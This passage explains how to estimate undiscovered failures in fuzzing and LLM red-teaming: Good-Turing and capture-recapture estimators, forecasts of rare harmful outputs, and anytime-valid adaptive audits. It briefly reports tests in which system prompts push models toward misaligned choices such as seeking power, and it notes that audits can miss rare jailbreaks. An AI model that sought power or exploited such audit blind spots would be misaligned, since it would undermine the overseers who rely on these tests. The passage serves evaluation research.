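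They tested this on eight programs with AFL++'s coverage guidance switched off, running each program 20 times. The new method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. On the database program SQLite, the true chance of new coverage fell to one in 1,000 after about six minutes. The new method would have stopped the test after seven minutes, and Good-Turing after almost six hours. On the image library Libpng, however, the new method's error was only 5% lower than Good-Turing's.

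New code usually contains no bug, so both methods still greatly overestimated the chance of finding one, an error that wastes time but is fairly safe. In four programs with bugs, the new method's average error was between 38 and 348 times the true risk, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for Good-Turing.

Lee and Böhme switched on coverage guidance and compared their method with two estimators from the 2021 work. The errors below are typical factors, calculated from the average error on a logarithmic scale.

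| Estimator | How it handles a changing search | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Counts singletons only since the fuzzer last added a seed | 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | Makes an estimate for each seed and takes a weighted average | 70 times too high |
| Mean Local with Lee and Böhme's correction | The same, but counts runs that contain singletons | 33 times too high |

None of these is accurate enough to decide when a guided search should stop. Mean Local at least errs on the side of caution, but a tester who relied on Reset could stop far too early.

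### The cost of finding one more

Testers may also stop because further discoveries would take too many resources. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran the greybox fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 programs to study how the computation needed to find more bugs grows. Finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but finding each additional bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines by some factor, perhaps two. On 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line relating the extra vulnerabilities found to the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97% of the variation.

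They took six-hour runs on one machine and divided the times by the number of machines, so that six hours became 45 minutes on eight machines, rather than running the experiments on large numbers of machines. The result about finding the same bugs faster follows automatically from this method, but the result about new bugs does not. The latter is probably optimistic, because real machines would lose some time coordinating.

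The pattern makes sense if some bugs are much rarer than others. Suppose one bug appears once in 1,000 tests, another once in 2,000, another once in 4,000, and so on. Each time the number of tests doubled, testers would find about one more bug.

Böhme and Falk also estimate what an attacker with more machines could find. Suppose Google's fuzzers have stopped finding bugs on 25,000 machines. Google then runs them for a month on 100 times as many, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then used 100 times as many machines as Google's larger run would find at most about five more. For an attacker with only twice as many, the paper gives a 15% chance of finding one. That seems too low. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is 15% of a hundredfold increase, so the attacker should find 15% of five bugs, or 0.75 on average.

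This attacker uses the same fuzzer with the same setup. A different tool could find bugs that Google's would almost never reach.

A long stretch without progress can also end suddenly. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo test, AFL had covered 70.5% of statements. Böhme's extrapolation predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% after another five minutes, but it reached 83.3%.

### Could a red team use these estimates?

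No published study appears to have applied Good-Turing or Chao1 to red-teaming results. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses Good-Turing, but in a theory of why models make things up.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) mentions what seems to be the nearest use, in which researchers used capture-recapture to estimate how complete an LLM security audit was. Capture-recapture compares two or more incomplete lists. If one red team finds 20 failures, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different failures, so about five remain. The arithmetic is the same as in error seeding, with the other team's findings in place of planted bugs. The method assumes that the lists are independent. If both teams start from the same published attacks, their lists will overlap more and the estimate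 will be too low.

Good-Turing estimation could work for some red-teaming methods. Perez and colleagues, for example, sampled from a fixed distribution when they had a model write half a million questions from one instruction. GPTFUZZER, Rainbow Teaming and PAIR change their prompts in response to earlier results, so estimates from their logs could be as misleading as in greybox fuzzing. Testers could avoid this by running the search, freezing its pool of prompts and its selection rule, and then drawing a fresh sample. The estimate would apply only to the frozen generator.

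A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a species. Suppose 1,000 successful prompts all have different wording but fall into ten harm categories, with 100 prompts in each. If each wording is a species, all 1,000 are singletons and the estimated chance of finding a new species is 100%. If each category is a species, there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. If the tester groups prompts by the trick they use, the estimate depends on the clustering rule and on how the tester counts prompts that, like some of Shelar and Desell's, fit no cluster.

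Judge errors matter more when estimating the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure than when estimating an ordinary failure rate, because a false alarm on an odd reply can look like a new kind of failure that happened once. If 1,000 tests produce 12 kinds of failure seen only once, and ten are false alarms, the estimate should be 0.2%, not 1.2%. A person can check those 12 replies in a few minutes.

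Failures that the judge missed are harder to find because someone has to read the replies it passed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a way to reduce this human work. Several model judges score every case, and a program adjusts each case's chance of human review as results come in. The method's confidence range remains valid whenever the tester stops. It estimates an average, such as a failure rate, so it would not show how many kinds of failure remain.

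### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Even an accurate estimate applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Developers usually want to know both how often ordinary users will encounter a failure and whether a determined attacker can cause one, and these questions require different tests.

For ordinary use, the sample should resemble real conversations, and the number of conversations matters as well as the failure rate. If one message in a million draws a harmful reply and users send 100 million messages a day, the model will give about 100 harmful replies a day. A test of 1,000 messages would have a 99.9% chance of finding no harmful replies.

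A model can fail very rarely in ordinary use and still be open to an attack that works reliably, because attackers choose their messages deliberately. A string of gibberish from GCG might work half the time, but ordinary users will practically never type it, so it has almost no effect on the failure rate they experience.

Even a sample consisting only of attacks can be misleading. The Llama 2 model that Samvelyan and colleagues retrained resisted nearly all prompts from earlier searches, but a new search still found prompts that worked. Testing the model on the old prompts would give a good estimate of how often attackers who reuse them would succeed, but would greatly underestimate the success of attackers who can search for new ones.

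Attack results don't show whether failures will occur in ordinary use either. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that an optimiser can find failures too rare to come up in practice. It can also miss failures by searching in the wrong place.

### Forecasting failures that testing has not shown

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures among many queries from a much smaller sample. They use the probability that a query draws a particular harmful output, even when that probability is tiny and the tester sees only refusals. GCG uses the same kind of information to guide its search.

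*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had earlier studied how to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. A test with no failures can't distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton worked on a narrower problem, estimating the chance that a particular token is the model's most probable next token.

Jones and colleagues rank the queries by probability and look at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that

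−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants. They estimate these from the ten most dangerous queries in the sample. For example, suppose that the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter again with each tenfold increase, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻⁴·⁵, or one in 32,000. For 100,000 queries, the figure is about one in 2,400.

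In the main experiments, a model generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets. Most forecasts concerned one specific harmful output, whose probability they could compute without sampling replies. The comparison method in the table fits a log-normal curve to the whole sample instead of using only the extremes.

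| Forecast | Typical error of the new method | Typical error of the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance that at least one reply is the harmful output | 20-fold | 320-fold |

Despite the 50-fold error, the absolute errors averaged less than two percentage points because many of these probabilities were very small. For the highest probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the new method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

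Because real users could receive harmful instructions in many different wordings, Jones and colleagues ran a smaller and more realistic test in which they sampled at least 100 replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The typical error was only about 1.5-fold. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. But sampling 1,000 queries 100 times takes 100,000 replies, as many as sending 100,000 different queries once each, so the method saves little here unless testers can estimate the probabilities with less computation. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries early if they are unlikely to be among the most dangerous.

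They also forecast whether a system prompt would make a model choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Forecasts are most useful when no system prompt in the sample has made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method.

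A red team could use such forecasts to divide its budget. Jones and colleagues tested whether forecasts could predict which would find the more dangerous attack query, a cheap model writing many queries or an expensive model writing fewer. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

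The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, so it suits ordinary use or attackers who keep sending the same kind of prompt, but not an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal. The largest sets used to check the forecasts were at most 1,000 times the size of the sample, so nobody has checked them for the billions of queries that a popular chatbot receives.

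### Audits that can stop at any time

Auditors often choose the next test based on earlier results and stop when they think they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way. An auditor who checks the result after every observation and keeps going long enough will eventually get a significant result, even if the model is sound. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by treating the audit as a series of bets.

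Suppose a model must answer correctly at least 90% of the time for every large group of inputs. The auditor suspects that it is right only 70% of the time on some group and starts with an imaginary $1. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the model is right exactly 90% of the time, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to profit. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however the auditor picks the tests and whenever the audit ends. Four wrong answers and five right ones would bring the money to about $23, which is enough to report a failure at the usual 5% level.

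Passing a model requires a second bet, that the groups the auditor is now choosing meet the standard. This bet starts only after the auditor has used up a preset budget of tests. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can do better than chance at awarding a pass before then. A pass means that this auditor's strategy did not keep finding bad groups. Unless the strategy is certain to find a bad group eventually if one exists, a pass does not show that there are none.

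The approach was tested on simulated models answering hard science questions, and some of the models had a weakness in chemistry. The best adaptive method detected the weakness more often than fixed-plan audits, which frequently passed flawed models. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could finish in 15 to 25 tests. None of the methods reported a failure in the sound model.

A second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the standard set at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without seeing the category labels. The best adaptive method detected the problem more often and with fewer tests than any other method except an auditor who knew the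 weak categories in advance.

In both experiments, a bad group had to make up at least 5% of all inputs. That minimum is reasonable for finding a topic the system handles badly, but a jailbreak may be a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and these audits were not designed to find anything so rare.

The budget also affects what a pass means. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting it to the number of tests a typical user might try, or higher when failures would be more dangerous. A model that passes with a typical user's budget could still fail against an attacker who makes a hundred times as many attempts or uses a better strategy. A developer worried about attackers would need an auditor who is at least as skilled as those attackers and willing to make as many attempts.
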